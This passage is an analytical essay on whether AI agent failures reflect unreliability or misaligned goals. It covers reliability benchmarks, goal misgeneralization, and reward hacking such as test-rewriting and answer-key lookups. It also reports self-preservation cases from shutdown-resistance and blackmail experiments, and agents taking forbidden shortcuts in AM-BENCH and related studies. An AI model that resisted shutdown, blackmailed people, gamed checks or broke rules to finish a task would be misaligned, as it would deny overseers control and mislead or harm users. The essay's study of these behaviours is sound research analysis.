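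Consistency barely improved between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's accuracy on τ-bench was 79.5%, about 19 percentage points above GPT-5.2's. Predictability rose from 0.69 to 0.84, but overall consistency, which includes the order of actions and the resources used, rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. On GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

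Critics could reply that unreliability will disappear as models become more capable, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate agent would be consistent, but argue that agents are far from perfect accuracy and that researchers will keep introducing harder tests. In the table, the more accurate agents also got the same outcome more often, which gives the critics some support. The table supports them much less on rewording and on recognizing failures. The study used two benchmarks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, and it included no model released after May 2026, so its trend may not hold for newer or better-designed agents.

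### When the same task comes in other words

The study's most direct test of whether agents generalize to unfamiliar variants of a task is to reword the instructions. GPT-4o rewrote each task as a hurried user might type it, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The robustness score is accuracy on the rewritten tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Scores on the dashboard ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy when the wording changed.

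Rewording the requests hurt most leading models' performance only slightly on τ-bench, but it hurt several models much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misreadings matter less on τ-bench because a reworded request to change a flight still leads to the same few database operations. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may begin a different web search, and each later step builds on what it finds. An agent could therefore do well in a controlled trial but be more sensitive to wording on open-ended tasks.

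This result fits the skeptics' account. A typo does not change what the user wants, so a failure caused by one looks more like poor generalization than like the pursuit of another aim. But some of the rewritten tasks were not equivalent to the originals. In one example from the paper, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. The rewritten task is to find the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Other rewrites may have made tasks harder. The cap also makes the scores slightly too low, because lucky runs on the rewritten tasks can't raise a score above 1, while unlucky ones lower it.

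Agents coped much better with broken tools than with changes in wording, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. But the test of broken tools may have been easier. Although the testing program triggers a fault on 20% of calls, in the published pseudocode it makes up to three recovery attempts before the agent receives an error. These attempts succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only 10.5% of faults remain (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and the agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls. Rabanser and colleagues also note that their tests cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice, and leave out major changes to databases and software interfaces.

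### Why an agent fails at a task it has already solved

Rabanser and colleagues measured inconsistency but did not establish its cause. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for a cause in about 7,000 recorded runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Notion and Google Calendar. The benchmark's creators had run each of 22 models three times on every task. Lee sorted 2,286 model-task pairs by their results.

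| Result over three runs | Combinations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always solved | 286 | 12.5% |
| Sometimes solved | 515 | 22.5% |
| Never solved | 1,485 | 65.0% |

Lee treats tasks that a model never solved as signs of missing capability, and tasks it sometimes solved as signs of unreliability. Three runs are too few to distinguish the two reliably. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task would fail all three runs 51% of the time. Some of the 65% therefore probably reflect unreliability instead.

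The mixed cases allow a useful comparison because the model and the task stayed the same from run to run. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. Lee then scored each run's match with this list by dividing the number of tools in both by the number in either, so a perfect match scores 1. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. In Lee's statistical model, this difference is associated with a chance of success about 5 percentage points higher.

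Lee argues that agents drift away from a workable path gradually. Successful and failed runs did not differ statistically significantly during the first half of the work. After an agent called a tool outside the usual set, the chance that its next call would also be outside the set rose by 22.7 percentage points from a baseline of 18.1%. In one example, GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone on the code-hosting site GitHub. One run finished in six steps. Another made the same first five choices, then switched to a different tool for fetching web pages, made 32 more calls outside the usual set and never wrote the required file.

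To claim that drift causes failure, Lee assumes that the randomness in each run is unrelated to how the run would otherwise have turned out. Lee supports this assumption by showing that an agent's first choice of tool did not predict success. But randomness affects everything in a run, including how the model interprets files. Misreading a file may cause the model both to choose unusual tools and to fail. Lee acknowledges that the data can't rule out a hidden cause like this.

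The difference may also appear late because failure causes the mismatch, rather than the reverse. An agent that is already in trouble may start trying unusual tools, and one that gives up early may never use the tools that belong to the final steps. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that match least, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. An experiment with actual restarts would be better evidence, but Lee leaves it to future work.

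Lee's counts also help interpret the Princeton finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 7.6% of the Toolathlon tasks at least once and none of them all three times. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, solved 57.4% at least once and 30.6% every time. The formula (2p − 1)² gives Gemini a consistency score of about 0.93 and Claude about 0.76, because Gemini failed most tasks on every attempt. But of the tasks each model solved at least once, Claude failed at least one attempt on 47% and Gemini on all of them. The more capable model was therefore more consistent on tasks within its reach.

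### How small error rates compound

Small error rates matter more on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, it will complete a 20-step task 82% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Skeptics can use this to explain why an agent that looks impressive in a short demonstration fails at a day's work. But by the same formula, agents could improve quickly. If accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

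The assumption that errors are independent fails when agents notice and repair their mistakes. An agent whose search returns an error can try again or use another search engine. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps contain a lasting error, and it again completes 100 steps 90% of the time. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors accepted in May 2026 that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck, and repair may help explain how. Repair works only if the damage can be undone, which isn't guaranteed when an agent deletes a company's production database, as Replit's agent did in 2025.

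Errors also aren't independent when one mistake makes another more likely, as in Lee's results. A stray tool call raised the chance of another by 24.7 percentage points in failed runs and by 20.7 in successful ones, which may mean that the successful agents recovered more often. Clustering does not necessarily make agents less successful overall, because if the same number of errors falls in fewer runs, more runs have no errors. The 37% figure is therefore only a benchmark, and real agents may do better or worse depending on how their errors cluster and how many they repair.

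### Reliability does not guarantee the right aim

Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can score well on all these measures and still pursue an aim its user did not intend. The scores measure how steadily an agent performs under the chosen tests, but not whether it achieved a steady result by the method the user wanted.

Researchers who audited the GAIA tests found that the folder available to the agent contained a file with the correct answer, and that some file paths revealed the benchmark's name. They also found many cases in which the agent went straight to a website that hosted the answer key. Before producing the final results, they removed the answers from the files, hid the benchmark's name and blocked common sites that hosted the key.

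An agent that found the answer key every time could score 100% for accuracy and 1 for consistency, and its high confidence would be justified, even though looking up the answers defeats the purpose of the test. These lookups are not failures of skill, since the agent got the right answer. They do not prove a misaligned goal either, because many GAIA questions require web searches and a model may have followed the most relevant result.

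## What separates a wrong goal from a missing skill?

Video games give clearer examples than leaked answer keys because researchers control everything an agent encounters in training and can check afterwards what it learned to do.

### The coin that moved

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on many levels, rewarding them only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

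Langosco and colleagues call it a failure of capability when an agent dies or gets stuck before reaching the coin. When an agent skillfully runs past the coin, they call it goal misgeneralization, meaning that the system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong end. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, so the reward didn't favor the intended goal. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin much more often.

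Success rates can make this kind of failure look like partial success. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent probably collected most of its coins because they lay in its path, and the small difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

The agent clearly kept its skill at running and jumping, but a skeptic could still object that it lacked another skill because it never learned to recognize coins. Some evidence supports this objection. The training method used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

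*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) addresses this objection by adding a condition about capability. Under its definition, a system misgeneralizes its goal in a new setting if it is capable of the intended task there but its behavior fits some other task instead. A system counts as capable if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would make it do the task well. The coin agent therefore meets this condition only if it could quickly learn to go for coins. The 2% result doesn't settle whether it could, because those agents trained with some randomly placed coins from the start.

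Shah and colleagues illustrate both a missing skill and a wrong goal with a single agent. It had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully around the obstacles and lost more and more reward. It could observe these losses but kept following the bot. Doing nothing would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made the result worse.

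The definition also covers errors that most people would call stupid. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about sums with two unknown values, in which the computer asked for each value before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" They describe this as the unintended goal of asking at least one question before answering. A skeptic would call it brittleness, and both descriptions can be right because Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as one kind of generalization failure. Evidence that a system generalized badly therefore isn't evidence against a wrong goal. But "goal" here means much less than the public debate suggests, because the definition requires neither a desire nor any inner representation of the goal. Many of the examples were designed to produce the effect, so they don't show how common it is.

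### Trying and succeeding

Another way to tell a wrong goal from a missing skill is to ask what the system is trying to do. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because it was trying to get H what H wanted. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. If a system has so little ability that it can't recognize or communicate with H, it may make no sense to ask whether it is aligned with H.

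The two definitions can give different answers about the apples. The assistant is able to buy oranges, it doesn't buy what H prefers, and its behavior fits the aim of buying apples, so this could be a misgeneralized goal under Shah and colleagues' definition, taken literally. Under Christiano's definition, it is an honest mistake. We can't tell which description is better from one visit to the shop. We might be able to tell by informing the assistant that H prefers oranges, because an assistant that was only misinformed would then buy oranges.

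Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise, partly because it is unclear how words such as "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI. He also rejects the assumption that a system's motive is whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but that doesn't mean people are motivated to have as many descendants as possible. Researchers therefore have to study the system itself to find out what it is trying to do.

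### What it means to call a system goal-directed

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about goals without first settling what goes on inside a system. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, explains that people predict the weather from the laws of physics and a computer from what its designers built it to do. With an animal or a person, they take what Dennett called the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals and predicting that it will act to serve those goals. People playing chess against a computer usually do the same, since expecting it to play a strong move works better than tracing its circuits.

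On this view, calling a system goal-directed is a claim about how to predict its behavior, not about consciousness or feelings. Dennett sometimes extends the stance even to a thermostat, but it is more useful for some systems than others. Attributing a goal to a thermostat adds nothing, because anyone who knows how the switch works can predict the heating just as well without it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies Dennett to AI safety, recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a given system as an agent, rather than arguing over whether AI systems "are agents."

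Langosco and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They took a path through a small grid and worked out how probable it was under two hypotheses. One was a mixture of agents, each heading for a different square:

p_agent(path) = Σ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The other was a mixture of "devices", which follow rules for moving from each square without aiming at anything:

p_device(path) = Σ P(path | rule) × P(rule)

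If the path is more probable under the hypothesis that the system is goal-directed, but earns little of the intended reward, the system has misgeneralized its goal. One policy reliably went to the place where the goal had been in training, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was goal-directed. Another policy had memorized a single route and moved randomly everywhere else, and the method gave it a probability of less than 7%. The method worked because a small grid has few possible goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in a large environment it is hard to specify the plausible goals in advance, and the calculation quickly becomes impossible.

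Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, devised a test that does work on language models. It compares how well a model does a whole task with how well it should do, given its skill at the parts:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result predicted from skills − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded the model's errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model averages 16 cm. The model's score is (16 − 15)/(17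 − 15), or 0.5. A model that estimates heights poorly can still score 1 if it builds towers as tall as its limited skill allows.

Most of the models, which dated from spring 2025 or earlier, fell short of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when height estimation was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, then built its towers without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results but left them well below the level predicted from its skills.

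These results add a third possibility besides a missing skill or a wrong goal, since a model may have the skill but not use it. They also count against the view that every failure is incapacity. But the test measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so it can't show whether the model has a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A model could therefore score low because it pursues the stated goal weakly or because it was successfully trained towards a different one. It could also have trouble combining the steps, although, judging by the researchers' logs, the models nearly always understood how the steps fitted together.

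### Is reward hacking a fault or a wrong goal?

A reward hacker scores well on the measure its developers chose, unlike the coin agent, which scored poorly on a correct reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered. Its reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head.

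One side regards a wrong goal as an ordinary software fault, in which the developers specified the wrong target and the program optimized it. A reader commenting on the essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* asked why every departure from ideal behavior, including an old-fashioned bug, shouldn't then count as an alignment problem. The reader saw alignment as worth studying because it dealt with a new kind of failure, in which a machine acts as if it were hostile, and not just the usual difficulty of writing software. The reader thought most of the essay's examples, which range from invented facts and flattery to coding agents that rewrite tests, were not failures of this kind.

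The essay takes the other side. It imagines a military drone that shoots a child, either because it cannot aim or because it learned to shoot people in hats, which all the soldiers in its training data wore. Better aim would make the hat-shooting drone more dangerous. The essay argues that many familiar AI failures resemble this second case. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that faulty code passes is able to leave the test alone, but training taught it to make tests pass, which is not quite what users want.

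A drone that can't tell a soldier from a child in a hat lacks the skill of recognizing soldiers. Its goal is wrong, in Shah and colleagues' sense, only if it could learn to tell them apart with little extra training. Similarly, if reward hacking is only the result of a badly set task, it should stop once developers correct the score and not turn up in new forms elsewhere. The system should also show no sign of having information beyond the score about what the user wanted. The tomato agent probably fits this description, since its reward was its only instruction.

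A system competently pursuing a wrong goal would have to do the job properly, or at least describe correctly what the user wanted, when the shortcut was unavailable. If developers closed one shortcut, it would have to find another to the same score. It would also have to keep favoring the score when its instructions clearly ruled that out. A coding agent can meet these conditions because, unlike the tomato agent, it was trained on a lot of text about what programmers want from tests.

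An agent may also take a shortcut because it can't do the real task. It then lacks one skill and uses another to reach an outcome nobody wanted, so the unreliability and misaligned-goals explanations would both be partly right. This may be common where developers set tasks that are too hard. Evidence that an agent can't do the real task therefore doesn't rule out that it is competently pursuing a wrong goal.

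Once training is over, a coding agent usually gets no reward for passing a test, so if it rewrites the test, a faulty score can't be the direct cause. Training must have left it with a habit or an aim that carries over into deployment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly suggests that reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the source of its reward, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

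Official classifications don't settle the dispute. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, list "reliability challenges" and "loss of control" as separate kinds of malfunction. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 tests of agent safety. They put an email sent to the wrong person under tool misuse, reward hacking under goal misalignment, and hidden disobedience under loss of control. They say they classify some tool-related harms by root cause rather than by what the harm looks like. Classifying a real incident this way requires knowing its cause.

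### Signs of a wrong goal and their rival explanations

No single observation can identify the cause, but several kinds of evidence can narrow it down. If an agent remains skilled in a new setting but the outcome changes, a general loss of skill is not the explanation. Its aim may still be unclear, because one stretch of behavior usually fits several aims. The coin agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall. When Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there. A skeptic can still say that it had learned a habit of moving right and jumping over whatever was in the way. A language model that seems to pursue an odd aim skillfully may also be copying, as when Gopher repeated the question-and-answer pattern of its ten examples.

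Finding new routes around obstacles is better evidence of an aim than repeating a fixed habit. *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's description of patterns in human affairs that persist by "absorbing physical perturbations and variations", which he says are the patterns we describe in terms of belief and desire. Everitt and colleagues looked for something similar by making a tower of blocks collapse and recording whether the model rebuilt it. But they warn that language models can get stuck in loops, repeating an output because they have just produced it, so persistence alone is weak evidence. Programmers on forums also often try one workaround after another, and a model may imitate them. An agent that tries many unusual tools without making progress, like those in Lee's study, may just not know what to do. New routes that keep leading to the same result are stronger evidence of an aim.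 Even then, an agent with the right goal would also work around obstacles, so this doesn't show that the aim is wrong.

If a model produces the same unwanted outcome on every run, that is evidence against random error. Ignorance could still explain it, because a model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it reliably. A faulty tool or a wrong answer key can also make an agent fail the same way each time. The evidence for a wrong goal is stronger when the outcome stays the same but the steps vary, since a fixed error would normally produce the same steps too.

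Changing the incentives helps distinguish a goal from a habit, as stating penalties for wrong answers did with guessing. If a coding agent stops rewriting tests once this no longer improves its score, it was probably rewriting them for the score. By this standard, the agent that kept following the bad guide as its reward fell was not pursuing reward. It may still have been trying to stay with the guide, which researchers could check by varying how hard the guide is to follow. This test is harder to apply to language models, because an incentive in a prompt is also text. A promised bonus may change a model's output because people in its training data work harder for a bonus, not because the model stands to gain anything.

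If clearer instructions stop the behavior, the simplest explanation is a misunderstanding, as with the assistant who bought apples, but an agent with some other aim might also comply when the instruction leaves no room for doubt. If the behavior continues, a wrong goal becomes more plausible, but so does an inability to follow instructions reliably. An agent on a long task may also have lost the instruction. Li and colleagues explain that when an agent's working text grows too long, its software may summarize it and silently drop a line such as "confirm before acting". They also cite evidence that models' refusal rates shift by 30 to 70% once the text exceeds 100,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process). Investigators should check that the model still had the instruction when it acted before they blame its goal.

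If a model knows that an act is unwanted, some kinds of ignorance can't explain why it did it. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark on which leading models sometimes recognized that they were violating a constraint and went ahead. This may point to a wrong goal, but a model can also write a correct sentence about what it should do without that sentence having much influence on its next action. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should measure its blocks again and then didn't, which is no reason to think it wanted a crooked tower. Researchers can test whether such a sentence has influence by removing or changing it and seeing whether the action changes. Asking the model afterwards what it knew gives weaker evidence, because it can work out the answer from the record.

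Real concealment would be stronger evidence of a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues argue that a model would have no reason to deceive its developers unless it in some sense knew that they didn't want what it was doing. But a false report doesn't by itself show concealment. OpenAI's o3 model made up a laptop when it had no record of where its numbers came from, and models also learn from human ratings to write reports that please people. A model may also be imitating the many stories about scheming computers in its training data. Extra work that served only to avoid detection would be better evidence, especially if the agent did it only when someone might be watching. Finding no concealment proves little, because an agent with a wrong goal has no reason to hide it without information that the goal is unwanted, and because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues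 report.

The signs are more persuasive together, because most rival explanations cover only some of them. Suppose an agent quotes a rule, finds a new way to break it, and then deletes the log. If the rule had dropped out of the text it was working from, the agent could not have quoted it. Random error rarely produces a new method that works. Imitation of a story could still explain all three acts, but anyone who relies on that explanation accepts that the system can carry out the acts in the story.

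### A goal for one task or for all of them

We can have good evidence that a system has a goal and still know little about how long the goal lasts. Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting, so on their account a system's behavior doesn't reveal a single goal that holds in every setting. A coding agent may work for fifty steps to make a test pass, then show no sign of that goal when asked for a recipe. Everitt and colleagues found that models kept roughly the same ranking for goal-directedness across four tasks, and suggest that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But this property seems to be how fully a model pursues whatever goal its user gives it. If a model had a lasting goal of its own, it would produce the same unintended outcome in unrelated tasks, without prompts that suggest that outcome. The evidence would be stronger if pursuing the outcome also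 made the model do worse at the assigned task.

Many arguments that AI could disempower humanity use a claim called instrumental convergence to explain how ordinary goals could lead to dangerous ones. According to this claim, power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will seek it. Thorstad divides this into three claims of increasing strength: power would help achieve a wide range of goals; a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue it; and they would probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. He calls the last claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that the leading defenses of instrumental convergence don't establish it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

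A system that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned in the broad sense of having an undesirable goal. A system that sought global power would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that this other goal outweighed everything. Thorstad thinks known cases of goal misgeneralization are far less extreme. In one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The agent was trained where keys were scarce, and it went out of its way to collect every key even when it had twice as many as it needed. Thorstad replies that this was a simple system, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He also told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked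 whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Thorstad's point about simple systems is fair, but the chatbot's answers are weak evidence about what it would do. Gemini 1.5 Pro also gave the right answer about measuring blocks. Understanding what people want helps make a wrong goal the better diagnosis, because Shah and colleagues' definition applies only to systems capable of the intended task. If a language model could explain why hoarding keys was a mistake and hoarded them anyway, its explanation would be evidence against missing skill. Thorstad has a stronger case that broad training makes crude mistakes of this kind less likely, though experiments would have to show how much less likely.

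Thorstad also disputes a mathematical argument for power-seeking by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward, and show that most ways of arranging those rewards among the states favor keeping options open over shutting down. Thorstad objects that this counts possible goals without showing which ones training is likely to produce. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, he writes, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. The coin experiment supports part of this objection, because training produced an aim that had always earned the same reward as the right one, rather than a random aim. But that result also makes the objection less reassuring, because developers may not notice which unintended aims their training rewards equally well.

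Thorstad identifies a gap between known misalignment and a permanent loss of human control, but serious harm can happen well short of such a loss. A drone that shoots people in hats needs no goal beyond its current mission. Likewise, the agents in the 2026 break-ins could have done everything they did with goals that lasted only as long as their tasks.

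## Does misbehavior persist when the instructions are clear?

If a model misbehaves because its instructions are unclear, clearer instructions should stop the misbehavior. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in shutdown experiments. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, had thirteen models solve a series of math problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, each model received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. The model could make the request and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and keep working.

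### The shutdown tests

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. He doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and gave them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% when they added that this instruction took priority over every other.

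Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran a version of the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times in each condition.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
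| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but the researchers counted any delay as noncompliance, so the other 93% weren't all sabotage. Often Gemini was trying to hand in its answers early or save its work. The researchers also found that it sometimes issued no command at all, apparently because it thought this was how to accept shutdown. The third condition changed both the priority of the instructions and the explanation of how to obey them, so some of the improvement may have come from runs in which Gemini was already trying to comply.

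Gemini's written reasoning suggested another source of confusion. In 89% of the runs where it was instructed to allow shutdown but did not comply at once, the reasoning raised the possibility that the warning was part of the real challenge. That guess is understandable, since the math was trivial and the warning was dramatic.

o3 and o4-mini also complied fully with the clarified instructions, over 500 runs per model. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, checked this on o4-mini with 100 runs per condition. The model resisted in about 15% of runs with Palisade's wording and in none with DeepMind's. In Palisade's own, larger test, it had resisted in 23.4% of runs.

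Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, though. In that condition, Palisade told the model to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", which few people would find unclear. The published figures for Grok 4 conflict. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under Palisade's most emphatic wording, whereas Thorstad gives 2%. The position of the instruction may account for the discrepancy, because Palisade saw more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message.

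Rajamanoharan and Nanda blamed unclear priorities and described the danger as one of accidents rather than misalignment. Palisade's researchers thought it most likely that reinforcement learning had taught some models to put finishing a task above following instructions carefully. Neither team concluded that models want to survive. The last condition in the table fits both explanations, since a model that strongly wanted to keep running should have resisted after the task as well.

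The remaining disagreement is about whether an excessive push to finish counts as a misaligned goal. When a user plainly puts shutdown first and a model carries on in two thirds of runs, the model is giving the task a priority that the user did not intend. A skeptic can reply that the user supplied the task, and that behavior which falls from 67% to 2% after a change of wording is a clear case of brittleness. Both descriptions fit Grok 4. But clearer wording offers limited reassurance, because developers can write it only for dangers they have thought of. A model that resists whatever interrupts its task may obey a rule about shutdown and still resist another interruption that no rule mentions.

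Thorstad gives further reasons not to infer much from these tests. They used a single task that involved no significant harm, and when the models were instructed to comply, most of the resistance came from one model out of thirteen. He argues that even if some models resist shutdown in some situations, it doesn't follow that future models will resist when their actions would cause a catastrophe. A model might resist being interrupted during a math quiz but not while doing something that endangers people. These are good reasons to reject a forecast of catastrophe based on the quiz, but they don't explain why Grok 4 disregarded a plain instruction.

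### Breaking a rule to finish the job

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses seven tasks that resemble ordinary work, because a quiz with a sudden shutdown warning looks like a puzzle. In one, an agent has to keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall. It can reduce the services and request more money, or it can take another team's credits without the finance approval that policy requires. Each task has eight versions, which differ in such things as how clear the rule against the shortcut is, whether someone is watching, how much is at stake and whether the proper route works. A program checks what the agent did, so the results do not depend on the agent's own account.

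Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, taking the shortcut in 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. 85% of the cases came from three of the seven tasks.

Blocking the proper route had the largest effect, raising the rate of forbidden shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 extra cases in 210 runs. The rule against the shortcut was equally clear whether or not the proper route was open, so confusion about the rule can't explain the increase. The agents took the shortcut more often when they needed it to finish, as a system that aims to finish would. Telling them that success was critical had no comparable effect, so they don't seem to have been responding simply to dramatic language.

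A skeptic can point out that agents refrained from the shortcut in most runs, even when they had no other way to finish. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that the behavior need not come from strategic planning against human interests. An agent whose training mostly rewarded finished tasks may never have learned that reporting failure is an acceptable result. More training might correct this limited fault, but it lies in what the agent aims at rather than in its skill.

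### Threats, opportunities and belief in the scene

The blackmail case that Mitchell attributed to its science-fiction prompt comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, led by Aengus Lynch. Lynch and colleagues had partly tested this explanation by varying the scenario. In one variation, they gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacements would have the same priorities, but most models still resorted to blackmail.

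In that variation, some models wrote that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be bad for it. Others doubted that the new model had the same priorities, and a few invented ethical rules that permitted self-preservation. The researchers could not tell how much of the behavior came from a wish for self-preservation, how much from bad reasoning and how much from suspicion of the setup. The invented rules are confabulations, which a skeptic can see as familiar unreliability, but a model that confabulates an excuse can still write a coherent series of threatening emails.

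Explicitly prohibiting such conduct made it less common but did not eliminate it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. If the model had been performing for its testers, it should have blackmailed more often when it wrote that it was being tested. But the researchers sorted these runs by what the model wrote and did not assign the belief at random, so whatever made it call the situation real may also have made blackmail more likely. The model may also have been imitating a character in a story, in which case it would write both the character's belief that the situation was real and the character's crime.

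University of California researchers proposed a similar explanation for a related finding, that models sometimes act to keep other models from being shut down. They suggested that models could be reproducing a human instinct to protect others, learned from human data (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's scenes were few and contrived. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, wrote 35 less contrived ones, covering five kinds of threat in each of seven industries. The threats include a planned shutdown, a change to the agent's goals and the loss of a useful tool. Each scene also contains an opportunity for misconduct, such as a chance to mislead someone or avoid a control. The agent encounters both the threat and the opportunity during routine work. Zhang and colleagues ran each scene 25 times on ten models, then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives misconduct rates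 for five of the models.

| Model | Both present | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The last column is evidence against random error, because an agent that misbehaved by chance should have done so in ordinary scenes too. But the rest of the table doesn't fit a simple drive for self-preservation. Without a threat, Grok 4.20 behaved nearly as badly and GPT-5.4 mini behaved slightly worse. For these models, having a way to misbehave was mostly enough. An agent that uses any useful method it finds, without checking whether it is acceptable, would produce the same pattern.

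Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate bad values from poor understanding. They had GPT-5 mini read each agent's reasoning and record whether the agent noticed the threat, noticed the opportunity, recognized that using it would be wrong, and gave a reason for its choice. They called misconduct a value failure if all four were present. If any were missing, they allowed that the agent might have lacked capability, or that its reasoning might not reflect how it reached its decision.

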